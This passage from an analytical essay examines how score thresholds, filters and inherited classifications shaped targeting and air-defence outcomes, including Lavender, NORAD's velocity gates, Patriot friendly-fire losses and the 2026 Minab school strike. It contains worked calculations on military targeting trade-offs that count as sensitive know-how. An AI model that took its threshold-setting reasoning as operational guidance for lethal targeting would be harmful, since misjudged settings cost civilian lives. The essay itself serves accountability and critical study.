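The real figures could be better than these. If Lavender ranked people well and many militants scored just below the old threshold, the added names might be nearly as reliable as the rest. But the size of the two armed groups limits how accurate the list could be. If they had 30,000 members between them, a list of 37,000 people could be at most 81% correct, even if it included every member. Estimates of the groups' strength vary too much to apply this to the real list, but an officer with better estimates could have quickly calculated the limit.

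Changing the score threshold also alters the effect of other limits. Two officers told +972 that the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior operative, whereas it had previously permitted none for low-ranking targets. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order on the first day of the war let officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike, which supports that part of their account. Such a limit is based on weighing civilian deaths against the value of killing an operative, so it assumes that the target is an operative. If 90% of targets are operatives, a limit of 15 per strike permits up to about 17 civilian deaths for each operative killed. Among the added names in the table, where the share of operatives is 60%, it permits up to 25. These figures don't include the men wrongly marked as operatives.

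### Good and bad reasons for lowering a threshold

Lowering a threshold in wartime can be justified. If an armed group begins to fire rockets at towns every day, missing one of its launch crews does more harm than it did a month earlier, so the best threshold is lower. An army that could never adjust its thresholds would still be weighing missed targets against false identifications as it did the year before.

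B. gave a different kind of reason: commanders had run out of targets and shouted for more. This applies the capacity rule to aircraft instead of analysts. The air force gives up less by carrying out a strike when its aircraft are idle, but a person wrongly marked suffers as much harm as before, and the evidence against him hasn't improved.

B. himself defended the statistical approach. He said he trusted it far more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and that the machine "did it coldly". His argument has merit, since grief and anger can distort an officer's judgement and a fixed rule treats every case alike. But that benefit depends on the rule staying fixed. If officers lower the threshold because their superiors are shouting, the decisions are again subject to the pressure the rule was supposed to exclude, and it now affects thousands of names at a time.

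Another officer argued that it isn't worth spending an analyst's time on a junior militant. That is a reasonable objection to fully investigating 37,000 people, but a sample needs far fewer. Suppose staff check 50 of the names added in the table and find 30 correct. The 95% confidence interval for the share correct is about 46% to 74%, which is wide but excludes 90%. If each careful check takes an hour, ten analysts can finish in five hours. Staff could also sample each score band in advance, so that commanders in a hurry would have a tested range within which to change the threshold.

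In +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, published later that month, Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch called the technology problematic but said that people decide how it is used. B.'s account fits that view well. In it, people chose the definition, accepted the sample and moved the threshold, and nothing he described required the software to malfunction.

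### The velocity gates

The NORAD case began with the opposite error. NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, had designed its surveillance mainly to detect bombers and cruise missiles, which are large or fast. In late January 2023 a Chinese surveillance balloon drifted over Alaska and Canada and then across the United States. A US fighter shot it down off South Carolina on 4 February.

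General Glen VanHerck, then commander of NORAD, explained the radar settings at a press briefing on 12 February (*Melissa Dalton Assistant Secretary of Defense for Homeland Defense and Hemispheric Affairs*, Department of Defense, 2023). He called the minimum speeds "velocity gates". Radars can also filter by altitude and, according to FlightGlobal, by size. After the balloon, NORAD adjusted some of the gates to pick up smaller and slower objects.

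His Canadian deputy, Lieutenant-General Alain Pelletier, told members of parliament on 17 February that NORAD had gone back and analysed its data before changing the filter, according to the record on openparliament.ca. He said the trade-off was a risk of more false contacts, perhaps from birds or dust in the wind, which NORAD would monitor.

NORAD's procedure was better than the one B. described, because NORAD had evidence of a serious miss, looked at recorded data and anticipated the errors the new setting would cause. Radar recordings are particularly useful for this because engineers can run last month's data through a proposed filter and count the extra contacts it would have shown each day. NORAD has not published the results of its analysis.

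The change came late, however. *Revisiting the February 2023 Incidents Concerning High-Altitude Objects over North America* (Glesby and Lackenbauer, 2025) recounts that the intelligence community knew of four similar Chinese balloons that had flown near American territory between 2016 and 2020. NORAD learned of them from the intelligence agencies because its own sensors had not detected them. At the briefing, a reporter asked why NORAD hadn't changed the gates in August 2022, when the administration briefed Congress on the balloons. VanHerck replied that NORAD hadn't necessarily seen a need. Melissa Dalton, a Pentagon official, said that analysts had understood much of the intelligence only in retrospect, and that the 2023 balloon was quite different because it had crossed the whole country.

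### Three more objects

Fighters then shot down three more objects: one off northern Alaska on 10 February, one over Canada's Yukon territory on the 11th and one over Lake Huron on the 12th. Pelletier said the new filter had probably made the detections possible. Dalton said the radar changes "may at least partly explain" them. Operators were also on heightened alert, so the filter probably wasn't the only cause. President Biden said on 16 February that there was no evidence of a sudden increase in the number of objects in the sky.

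None of the three has turned out to be a threat. Searchers found no debris from the Alaska object. The Yukon object may have been a hobby balloon belonging to the Northern Illinois Bottlecap Balloon Brigade, which lost contact with one of its balloons around then. Glesby and Lackenbauer consider this the most compelling theory, but no wreckage has confirmed it. Debris that washed up on the shore of Lake Huron probably came from a company that sells weather-monitoring equipment. According to Task & Purpose's *After dubious shootdowns, NORAD now checks with balloon hobbyist groups*, a hobby balloon of this kind costs between $12 and $200, and the missile used over the Yukon costs $400,000.

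### Did the response rules change with the filters?

A more sensitive filter changes what an "unknown contact" is likely to be. Suppose that under the old settings NORAD had ten unidentified contacts a month, of which two were foreign aircraft. The new settings add 50 slow contacts, of which one is a spy balloon. The share of contacts that are foreign aircraft or spy balloons falls from 20% to 5%. A rule for dealing with unknown contacts that was sensible at 20% may be far too aggressive at 5%.

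Officially, the rules for dealing with unidentified objects stayed the same. In the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on the United States Response to Recent Aerial Objects* (2023), Biden said the military had followed "established parameters" in dealing with the three objects. VanHerck could order an attack on his own authority only in response to a hostile act or hostile intent. For anything else, officials had to weigh the risk to sensitive sites, air traffic and people on the ground, and national leaders made the decision.

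NORAD's response to unidentified radar contacts seems to have become more forceful. It had sent fighters after such contacts for years, and some turned out to be birds or weather. VanHerck believed that the February incidents were the first time NORAD had fired at an object in American airspace. NORAD followed the Chinese balloon for about a week before shooting it down, but it shot down the Lake Huron object less than a day after radar first detected it, even though VanHerck had assessed that the object posed no military threat. If, for example, the number of slow contacts rises fivefold and the chance of firing at each rises fourfold, the number of shots rises twentyfold.

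Officials had reasons to act quickly. The Chinese balloon flew far above airliners, but the Alaska and Yukon objects were at about 40,000 feet, where airliners fly, and the Lake Huron object was at about 20,000. The Chinese balloon was also so large that dropping it on land would have been dangerous. Nobody could rule out that the smaller objects were gathering intelligence, and the Pentagon reported no damage on the ground from any of the shoot-downs. Mistakenly destroying an unmanned balloon does far less harm than mistakenly killing a person, so a much lower standard of evidence can be reasonable.

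Still, the government should have clarified its rules before the shoot-downs. On 12 February a reporter asked whether the more sensitive radars would now lead to almost daily shoot-downs. Dalton said the government was deciding "case by case". Four days later, after NORAD had already shot down all three objects, Biden announced that he had asked for "sharper rules" to distinguish dangerous objects from harmless ones. He also said the new rules would remain classified, and there appears to be no public confirmation that officials completed them.

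### Learning to recognise balloons

The main change afterwards was in the evidence available between detection and response. Steven Armstrong, a senior NORAD official, told Task & Purpose in 2024 that before February 2023 the command had not looked at any balloon websites. Staff began by searching for them on Google, then asked hobbyists which others to follow. They also became more careful about weak radar returns, which they used to dismiss quickly if the track was poor and there was bad weather or a bird migration nearby.

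In February 2024 fighters intercepted a small balloon over Utah at 43,000 to 45,000 feet. Martinez and Seyler (2024) report in *High-altitude balloon intercepted by US fighters 'likely hobby balloon', NORAD says* that NORAD judged it harmless and let it fly on. Two months later, according to Armstrong, NORAD used a public website to identify another hobby balloon, confirmed it with the owner, and sent up no fighters.

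By mid-2024 NORAD was detecting about a dozen hobby or weather balloons a week, or roughly 600 a year, and had apparently not gone back to the old filter. It could not reasonably send fighters after each one, so the more sensitive setting is workable only because staff can now easily identify most contacts by checking a website. The check adds information about the object that a second look at the same radar return would not.

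The equivalent for Lavender would have been to have analysts fully investigate the people added at a lower threshold. According to B., these people were treated the same as everyone else.

### What to write down

A change made during operations needs a short record. Neither case has a complete one in public, though NORAD may well have one that is classified:

| Item | Lavender, as the officers described it | NORAD, as officials described it |
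|---|---|---|
| Who ordered the change | Not reported | NORAD, with no individual named as giving the order |
| Why | Superiors demanded more targets | A balloon had exposed a gap |
| On what new test | None reported | Analysis of radar data, with no results published |
| For how long | Not reported | No end date announced |
| What happens to the added cases | The same as to earlier ones | Existing rules, with sharper ones requested after the shoot-downs |

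In the invented example, an honest entry might read: "Threshold lowered from 80 to 70 by the head of targeting, from 06:00 on 3 November to 06:00 on 4 November, because no targets remain above 80. Of 50 added names checked, 30 were correct. Added names require a full investigation before any strike." An officer would find this entry much harder to sign without its last sentence. The entry should also give the definition of an operative that the checkers used, because the figure of 30 correct names is hard to interpret without it.

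An air-defence unit under attack may need to change a filter within seconds, which leaves no time for this procedure. In that case the software can log the time, the user and the old and new values automatically, and the officer can add the reason afterwards. The change can then lapse after a day unless somebody renews it with test results. Lavender's lists are a poor example of such an emergency, because by the officers' account the army was looking for people at home in bed.

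An expiry time on a lowered threshold also has to apply to the cases it added. If officers lower the threshold on Monday and restore it on Tuesday, the 17,000 names added on Monday will stay on the target list unless someone removes them. Each name therefore needs a record of the threshold in force when the system flagged it. Otherwise, an officer who later looks at the list will see a threshold of 80 and may assume that everyone on it scored at least that.

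## Inherited settings and old classifications: Patriot in 2003 and Minab in 2026

An officer who lowers a threshold in wartime makes a decision, but many settings take effect without one because they are already in the system when a new model, unit or war arrives. An *inherited setting* is a threshold, weight or classification that somebody chose for an earlier model, place or mission and that later users carried over. The setting may have been an excellent choice for its original use.

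Settings like this contributed to deaths in two publicly known cases. In 2003 an American Patriot battery shot down a British aircraft, partly because the battery's software defined an enemy missile very broadly. In 2026 American missiles hit a school in Iran that US databases still listed as a military site.

### How settings outlive their reasons

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google pointed out that people often set decision thresholds by hand, for example to decide which emails count as spam. If the model is then updated on new data, the old threshold may no longer be valid, and correcting many thresholds across many models by hand is slow and error-prone. One remedy they mention is to have software recalculate each threshold using test cases that weren't used to train the model. An advertising company can get such cases easily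 because it soon learns who clicked, but an intelligence unit may wait months to learn whether a truck was a launcher, or may never find out.

A default can also stay in use after the person responsible for it has left. If the engineer who chose 0.60 changes jobs and the test report stays on a closed network, the next officer in charge has no reason to suspect that the figure was a judgment call. NORAD kept its old speed filters, which suited bombers and cruise missiles, until a balloon revealed that they could miss slow objects.

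Units also copy settings from each other. Suppose a brigade has spent a year adjusting 40 settings and sends the file to a newly arrived brigade, whose staff change only the three they understand. The other 37 still reflect the first brigade's terrain, sensors and enemy. Copying them is often sensible, because they are probably better than the factory defaults. Sculley and colleagues advise engineers to review configurations as carefully as code and to make differences between two configurations easy to see. That would help only partly here, because the risk lies in the 37 unchanged settings, which a comparison of the two files would not highlight.

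A bad setting can be hard to fix once people have adapted to it. Suppose nine out of ten slow radar contacts at a base are birds, and the operators have learned to ignore the faint ones. An engineer then improves the filter so that only half the contacts it shows are birds. If nobody tells the operators, they will keep ignoring faint contacts and miss real drones. Sculley and colleagues describe a similar effect when engineers build one model to correct another's errors, where improving the original model can make the whole system worse.

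Classifications in a database can go out of date without any model being involved. Suppose that 1% of military buildings pass to civilian use each year. A record that was certainly right when an analyst made it then has a 95% chance of still being right after five years, and about 90% after ten. A limit on the age of data therefore works like a threshold on a probability. A headquarters that insists on 95% certainty has to check such records again every five years, and one that insists on 99% has to do so every year. (The 1% is invented, and the real rate must differ a lot between a missile silo and an office block at the edge of a town.)

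### The same threshold in a new region

A threshold can become unsuitable when a unit moves to a new theatre, even if the software works as before. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of launchers and wrongly flags 2% of other vehicles. A unit uses it in a region where 10% of vehicles are launchers, then moves to one where only 2% are.

| | First region | Second region |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles examined | 10,000 | 10,000 |
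| Launchers among them | 1,000 | 200 |
| Launchers flagged | 800 | 160 |
| Ordinary vehicles flagged | 180 | 196 |
| Precision | 82% | 45% |

Fewer than half the flags are now correct, though nothing in the system has changed. A tester who repeated the original tests would find the same two error rates and could honestly report that the software was working properly. The unit's one clue is that it now gets 356 flags instead of 980, but a busy headquarters might simply be glad to have fewer to handle.

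If the scores were calibrated in the first region and the threshold there was 0.80, staff can work out what the same threshold means in the second:

1. In the first region, the odds that a vehicle is a launcher are 1 to 9 before anyone looks at it. A score of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1, so the evidence must have multiplied the odds by 36.
2. In the second region the odds start at 1 to 49. The same evidence brings them to 36 to 49, a probability of about 42%.
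3. To reach a true 80% in the second region, the evidence has to multiply the odds by 4 × 49, or 196. In the first region, evidence that strong would have produced odds of 196 to 9, which is a score of about 0.96.

The unit therefore has to raise the threshold from 0.80 to about 0.96 to keep its meaning, and it will catch fewer launchers as a result. A unit that moves in the opposite direction and keeps 0.96 will miss launchers it could have found.

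This correction assumes that launchers look the same in both regions and that ordinary vehicles do too. If farmers in the second region drive covered trucks about the size of a launcher, the classifier will wrongly flag more than 2% of ordinary vehicles. The new rate can't be calculated from the old one, so somebody has to test the software on local traffic.

Hospitals have measured such drift over long periods because they find out which patients fell ill. Sharon Davis and colleagues (2017) built several models to predict acute kidney injury in American veterans' hospitals and tracked their performance for nine years. The models kept ranking patients well but overestimated their risk, and among the simpler statistical models the overestimate grew over time. The overestimate was closely linked to changes in how common the injury was. Vallijah Subasri and colleagues (2025) studied a model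 that predicted deaths at seven Toronto hospitals, and found the most harmful shifts when they trained it on community hospitals and tested it on academic ones. A military system would probably drift faster, because an enemy changes its behaviour on purpose.

### Patriot's clock in 1991

Patriot is an American system that fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. On 25 February 1991, twelve years before the British aircraft was lost, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile because its software relied on an outdated assumption. The Scud hit a barracks and killed 28 Americans.

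The Register's *Patriot missile* quotes at length from the GAO's investigation. The software predicted where a Scud would appear next and examined only that part of the sky, called the "range gate". The prediction depended on the Scud's speed and the time on the system's clock. The computer stored the time with limited precision, and the resulting error grew the longer the computer ran. The GAO calculated that the gate was off by about 55 metres after 8 hours and by 687 metres after 100 hours; the battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

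The clock was good enough for Patriot's original purpose, because the designers had not expected the system to face Scuds or to run for days without a break. Israeli data revealed the problem to the Army two weeks before the attack, and programmers corrected the software, but the new version reached Dhahran the day after the attack. In the meantime, the Army had warned users about very long running times, but crews could hardly act on the warning because, according to the GAO, the Army had not told them how long was too long.

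### The loss of Tornado ZG710

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border was watching for ballistic missiles. A British Tornado, ZG710, was returning to its base in Kuwait, the second of a pair. As the aircraft began to descend, the battery's screen showed the symbol for an *anti-radiation missile*, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters, apparently heading straight for the battery. The system sent a coded request for identification and received no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing the two men in the Tornado, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

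Patriot's software recognised hostile missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of a reply to an identification request. The British board of inquiry found that the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were "very broad" because they covered the many types available worldwide, and that the Tornado's descent met them. The board considered that the criteria "should have been much tauter, based on the known ...", and concluded that they contributed to the accident.

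The criteria defined a category rather than a cut-off on a score, but broad criteria have the same effect as a low threshold, with fewer misses and more false positives. They made sense as a default, because a battery that fails to recognise an anti-radiation missile may lose its radar and its crew, and Patriot's makers sell it to countries with different enemies. The worldwide list became a poor choice once the battery was in a particular war with many friendly aircraft overhead.

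According to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), Iraq fired no anti-radiation missiles at coalition ground systems during the war. Every Iraqi anti-radiation missile that Patriot's software reported was therefore a false positive, though nobody could have known that in advance. Tighter criteria would have left some risk of missing a type that Iraq was not expected to have. The board asked only that the criteria reflect what was already known about Iraq.

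### Several causes for one accident

The board found other contributory factors, and most of them could have led to the accident even with better criteria:

- The Tornado's identification system had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the crew no warning. The board believed that a reply would have prevented the engagement.
- The rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the software had misclassified. The battery's crew had followed them.
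- Patriot crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.
- The crew's training had concentrated on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms.

The crew's training had the same weakness as the software, because it taught them to expect the same worldwide range of threats that the software searched for. A crew that had studied Iraq's weapons might have asked how likely an anti-radiation missile was. The Times adds that this crew was inexperienced and had no direct link to its battalion headquarters, where it could have asked about friendly aircraft.

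The American investigation was more favourable to the Patriot crew. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that, in its public summary, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's failed transponder. The investigation found that the crew had fired in perceived self-defence under existing procedures and had not been negligent. Nobody was charged or disciplined. This is compatible with the British findings, because a crew can follow its procedures even when those procedures and the system's settings are wrong for the place.

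Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longstanding critic of Patriot, doubted that the public knew the whole story. He told The Register that the battery's data recorder had apparently not been running, which left no reliable record of what the operators saw. He also estimated that the Tornado was flying at no more than about Mach 0.8, while the only anti-radiation missile in the area, the American HARM, flies at about Mach 2. Broad criteria may explain how the software confused the two, since a speed range that covers every type of anti-radiation missile in the world might also include a descending jet. The published findings don't give the speeds, so outsiders can't check this.

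### 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success over the whole war. Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of those engagements were certain or near-certain successes, and the ninth was a probable success. But Patriot also shot down an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot, and in a third incident an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

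Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in those 30 days, or, in the board's rounded figure, 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. The 60 or so Patriot units in the area had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If the system made one fatal mistake per million observations, it would be expected to make two in two million. A failure rate that looks excellent in testing can therefore be too high when there are this many friendly aircraft.

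The board identified three main shortfalls. The identification system performed very poorly, as many exercises had already shown, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Air-defence systems did not share information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and designed for heavy missile attacks, which the board called a poor match for a war with few enemy missiles and a great many friendly aircraft.

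The report recommended giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft and repairs to the identification system. The full report is classified, and the public summary doesn't discuss the criteria for anti-radiation missiles. More operator control would not by itself have solved the problem of broad criteria, because an operator who relies on the same classification has little to correct it with. A safe corridor helps more directly because it adds information that the flight profile doesn't contain.

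### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The Pentagon has not published its investigation, so this account relies largely on unnamed officials who spoke to a few news organisations, mainly Bloomberg and CNN. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises Bloomberg's findings, and Aydogan (2026) summarises CNN's. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relies on a Los Angeles Times report that was probably Bloomberg's own June story, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

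The reports suggest this sequence:

1. The school building had once been part of a compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. By 2017 walls and separate entrances cut it off from the base. A commercial satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. US databases went on listing the site as military.
2. In 2019 an American analyst noticed changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no connection to the main database for targeting, so the note never reached the people who planned the strike.
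3. Early in 2026 planners prepared a very large opening attack. According to The New Indian Express, which also draws on Bloomberg, the collapse of negotiations left them only days to assess more than 1,000 potential targets.
4. The Pentagon's target-development software displayed alerts that some records needed to be verified again. CNN's sources said that senior officers set these alerts aside because they wanted to move quickly.
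5. Staff entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended target for the first day.
6. Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeteers, legal advisers and commanders reviewed the proposal. Their confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout.
7. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school.

The reported failure at Minab was that nobody corrected an inherited classification and officers ignored warnings about its age. No public report attributes the strike to a numerical score threshold. Nobody has reported what score, if any, Maven gave the site, or that a different cut-off would have removed it.

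### How many people died

Early death tolls were higher than later ones. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in March that at least 175 people had died. Aydogan cites Iranian state media for a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers, but Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives 168 as the state media's figure for all deaths. The higher toll may come from someone mistaking the total for the number of children.

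In April the prosecutor of Minab County lowered the official total from 168 to 156. He counted 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, had identified at least 157 dead by name by its October update, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026) gives a count of at least 156 from Drop Site News, whose reporters interviewed teachers, parents and rescuers. The later figures are probably close to the truth, because investigators matched them to names. Of the 120 pupils on the prosecutor's list, 73 were boys, so the common description of the school as a girls' school is wrong.

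### An old picture or an old label?

Many reports attribute the strike to outdated data. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers at Central Command had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence agency. CNN's sources said much of the intelligence for the war's opening targets was more than ten years old.

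The age of the pictures may not be the whole explanation. According to The Decoder, The New York Times also reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, but the playground markings were visible in 2018. If both reports are right, the military's pictures should already have shown signs of a school. To notice them, analysts would have needed to check what the building was as well as where it was. The Decoder reports that people reviewed the building several times but nobody updated the database.

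This exposes a trap in any limit on the age of data. Suppose a limit requires a review every two years, and a review resets the date on the record. An analyst who confirms the coordinates but doesn't reconsider the label will make a ten-year-old classification look new. The record needs separate dates for the location, the picture and the judgement that the site is military. (There is no public evidence that a reset date misled anyone at Minab.)

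The database, MIDB, made corrections difficult. It dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry. An automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the GAO had already pointed out longstanding deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. The problem predates the war with Iran. In Syria in the mid-2010s, American target data was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

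Anyone outside the military could find the school online, because it appeared on Google Maps and had its own website. *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, a Reuters investigation republished by The Business Standard, describes how long it had been online. Mark Cancian, a retired Marine officer at CSIS, told Reuters that Central Command would have had a longstanding list of potential targets in Iran. Such a list saves time when a war starts, but any labels that haven't been corrected are still on it.

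### The alerts that officers set aside

If CNN's sources are right, the military already had software that compared the age of a record with a limit and alerted users when the record was too old. The software seems to have worked, and one source said of the intelligence, "It was obviously old info." But users could ignore the alert and proceed.

If most records on a list of 1,000 targets are old, an alert on one of them hardly distinguishes it from the rest. Public reports don't say how many targets had alerts. If there were 700, a figure invented here for illustration, a full review taking two hours per target would need 1,400 hours of work, or almost four days for 30 analysts on 12-hour shifts. Checking one recent image of each site for ten minutes would take 117 hours, which ten analysts could manage in a single shift. This quick check would have had a good chance of revealing a playground,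 though it would miss a headquarters hidden in an ordinary office block.

CNN reported that analysts updated mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed ones until later. This order is sensible for avoiding misses, since a mobile launcher's position may be useless after an hour, but it is bad for avoiding false positives. A former barracks stays at the location listed in the database, so a missile aimed there will hit it even if the building is no longer military. The harm from a wrong label depends on who is inside, which is not a factor when sites are ranked by their threat to American forces.

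A fixed building can't drive away, either, so commanders could have struck the targets with fresh records first and postponed the others. The best objection is that officers move out of their headquarters once a war has started, and an attacker who waits loses the advantage of surprise. That is a reason to check a headquarters before the war starts, and perhaps to accept more risk with some of the records, but it doesn't justify putting a site with a decade-old label on the first day's list without checking it first.

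American doctrine also has an optional process called *target vetting*, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the operations, but it is unclear whether it vetted them. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism and that in 2017 he could hardly find people to do it, so by his account few people were left who could take responsibility for old records.

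### Who was supposed to notice?

Officials told Bloomberg that some users at Central Command had relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag old or contradictory records. It isn't clear why they expected this. That expectation may have been the most damaging assumption in the sequence, because a planner who believes software has already checked the records has a reason to ignore an alert or skip a second check.

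A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence points to a failure of the software. Two people who know the company's Pentagon contracts said the quality of the data is mainly the government's responsibility. On the public evidence, Palantir is right that the false label came from the government. It is still unclear whether Maven's screens made an old label look better supported than it was. A recommended target on a modern map may well look more current than the same entry in a database from the 1980s.

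The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Anthropic's Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Public accounts don't establish whether Claude helped recommend the school as a target. A language model working only from the old record would have had no more evidence against it than a person using the same record.

Specialists in civilian harm would have started by asking who uses a building, a question that the old classification seemed to have settled. But Central Command's team of these specialists had shrunk from ten people to one, and similar teams across the Pentagon had lost about 90% of their staff. Bloomberg's sources said that nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were in the air. With more than 1,000 targets, even a larger team might have run out of time and failed to save the school.

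### Investigations since the strike

President Trump said in March that he thought Iran had hit the school. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation pointed to the United States within days, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, later testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. The US government has still not formally accepted responsibility.

The full investigation began in March. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a related review of the intelligence. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the main investigation had been nearly complete for months, and that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. A Pentagon official said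 it was still under way. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the House Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. The Pentagon does not appear to have published the report by early December, after the elections. Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5*, from that month, still describes a lack of accountability for the strikes.

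On 17 September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the missiles had hit the building they were aimed at, which rules out a stray missile meant for the base next door. It said that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this went beyond negligence because the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which is not legally binding.

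The alerts could strongly affect that finding. An officer who set aside a specific warning about this site would find it hard to argue that he didn't know of the risk. But if almost every target carried the same warning, he could reply that he learned little from it about this one. Only the unpublished records can show whether the alerts were closer to specific warnings or routine ones.

The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission also found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without adequately verifying it. This finding fits less easily with the account of an old database entry, though both could be true. The old label may explain why nobody doubted that the building was military, and the report about a commander may explain why it was a target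 on the first day. But if there was recent intelligence about the site, somebody was paying attention to it shortly before the strike, which makes the failure to notice a school harder to explain.

### What Central Command changed

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, says Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command also uses more public information and has tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg the new functions had already caught some anomalies.

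These changes address the reported failures fairly directly. Public information could have revealed a school with its own website, and a stronger refresh procedure could have caught the old label even if nobody found the 2019 note. How well the new checks work is unknown, because no one has published how many wrong records they find, how many they miss or how often they raise a false alarm. They also depend on thresholds, because somebody has to decide how large an inconsistency must be before Maven flags it. If the setting is too sensitive, users will face another long list of alerts shortly before an attack, like the last one, which officers reportedly set aside.

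Maven also can't correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school that the database lists as a barracks, an analyst can take the site off that day's list, but the wrong classification stays in the database until somebody changes it. Until then, any planner who uses the database without Maven will inherit the error.

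## Whether human checking makes up for a badly set threshold

When critics worry about the settings in targeting software, military officials usually reply that a person decides every case. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) quotes Defense Secretary Hegseth telling senators in spring 2026 that "We follow the law and humans make decisions" and "AI is not making lethal decisions." If that fully answers the concern, a badly set threshold wastes analysts' time but does not cause deaths.

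### The case for relying on people

A threshold only determines what people look at, so a good analyst can reject many of the false alarms that a low one produces. On the invented road, a threshold of 0.60 wrongly flags 114 ordinary vehicles. An analyst who never made a mistake would reject all of them and keep the 19 launchers, which would make 0.60 the best of the three thresholds. Checking the flagged clips would take almost four and a half hours, at two minutes per clip.

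Without the software, the search might not happen at all. Joseph Votel, a retired general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, says in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that the military often left a lot of information "on the floor" because it had too few analysts.

People can also notice things that the software's categories don't cover. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) describes how Nick Ellison, an American squad leader, came across two young men firing a machine gun from a car in Kirkuk, Iraq, in 2004. He made eye contact with one of them, saw panic and ordered his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. Software designed to detect armed men would have flagged them correctly, so a higher threshold would not have protected them.

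But Ellison was close enough to see a man's face. An analyst who checks flags using the same drone video that the model processed has less to add, and a truck that looks enough like a launcher for the model to flag it may mislead the analyst too. Checking flags also can't recover launchers that the model didn't flag. At a threshold of 0.90, the unit misses ten launchers, however carefully somebody checks the 20 flags.

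Even for false positives, the threshold still matters if analysts make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly accept 10% of the ordinary vehicles they check and wrongly reject 5% of the launchers:

| Threshold | Flags to check | Launchers accepted | Ordinary vehicles accepted | Precision after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 133 | 18.1 | 11.4 | 61% |
| 0.80 | 64 | 15.2 | 4.8 | 76% |
| 0.90 | 20 | 9.5 | 1.0 | 90% |

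Human checking is worth having, since it raises precision at a threshold of 0.60 from 14% to 61%. But analysts who are equally careful with every flag still accept eleven times as many ordinary vehicles at 0.60 as at 0.90.

### Two thresholds instead of one

Organisations that can't check everything often use two thresholds. The software rejects cases below the lower one, accepts cases above the upper one and sends those in between to people. With calibrated scores, the cost rule gives both values. Let r be the cost of one check, and assume for now that reviewers never make mistakes:

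- Rejecting a case automatically has an expected cost of p × C_FN.
- Accepting it automatically has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP.
- Checking it costs r.

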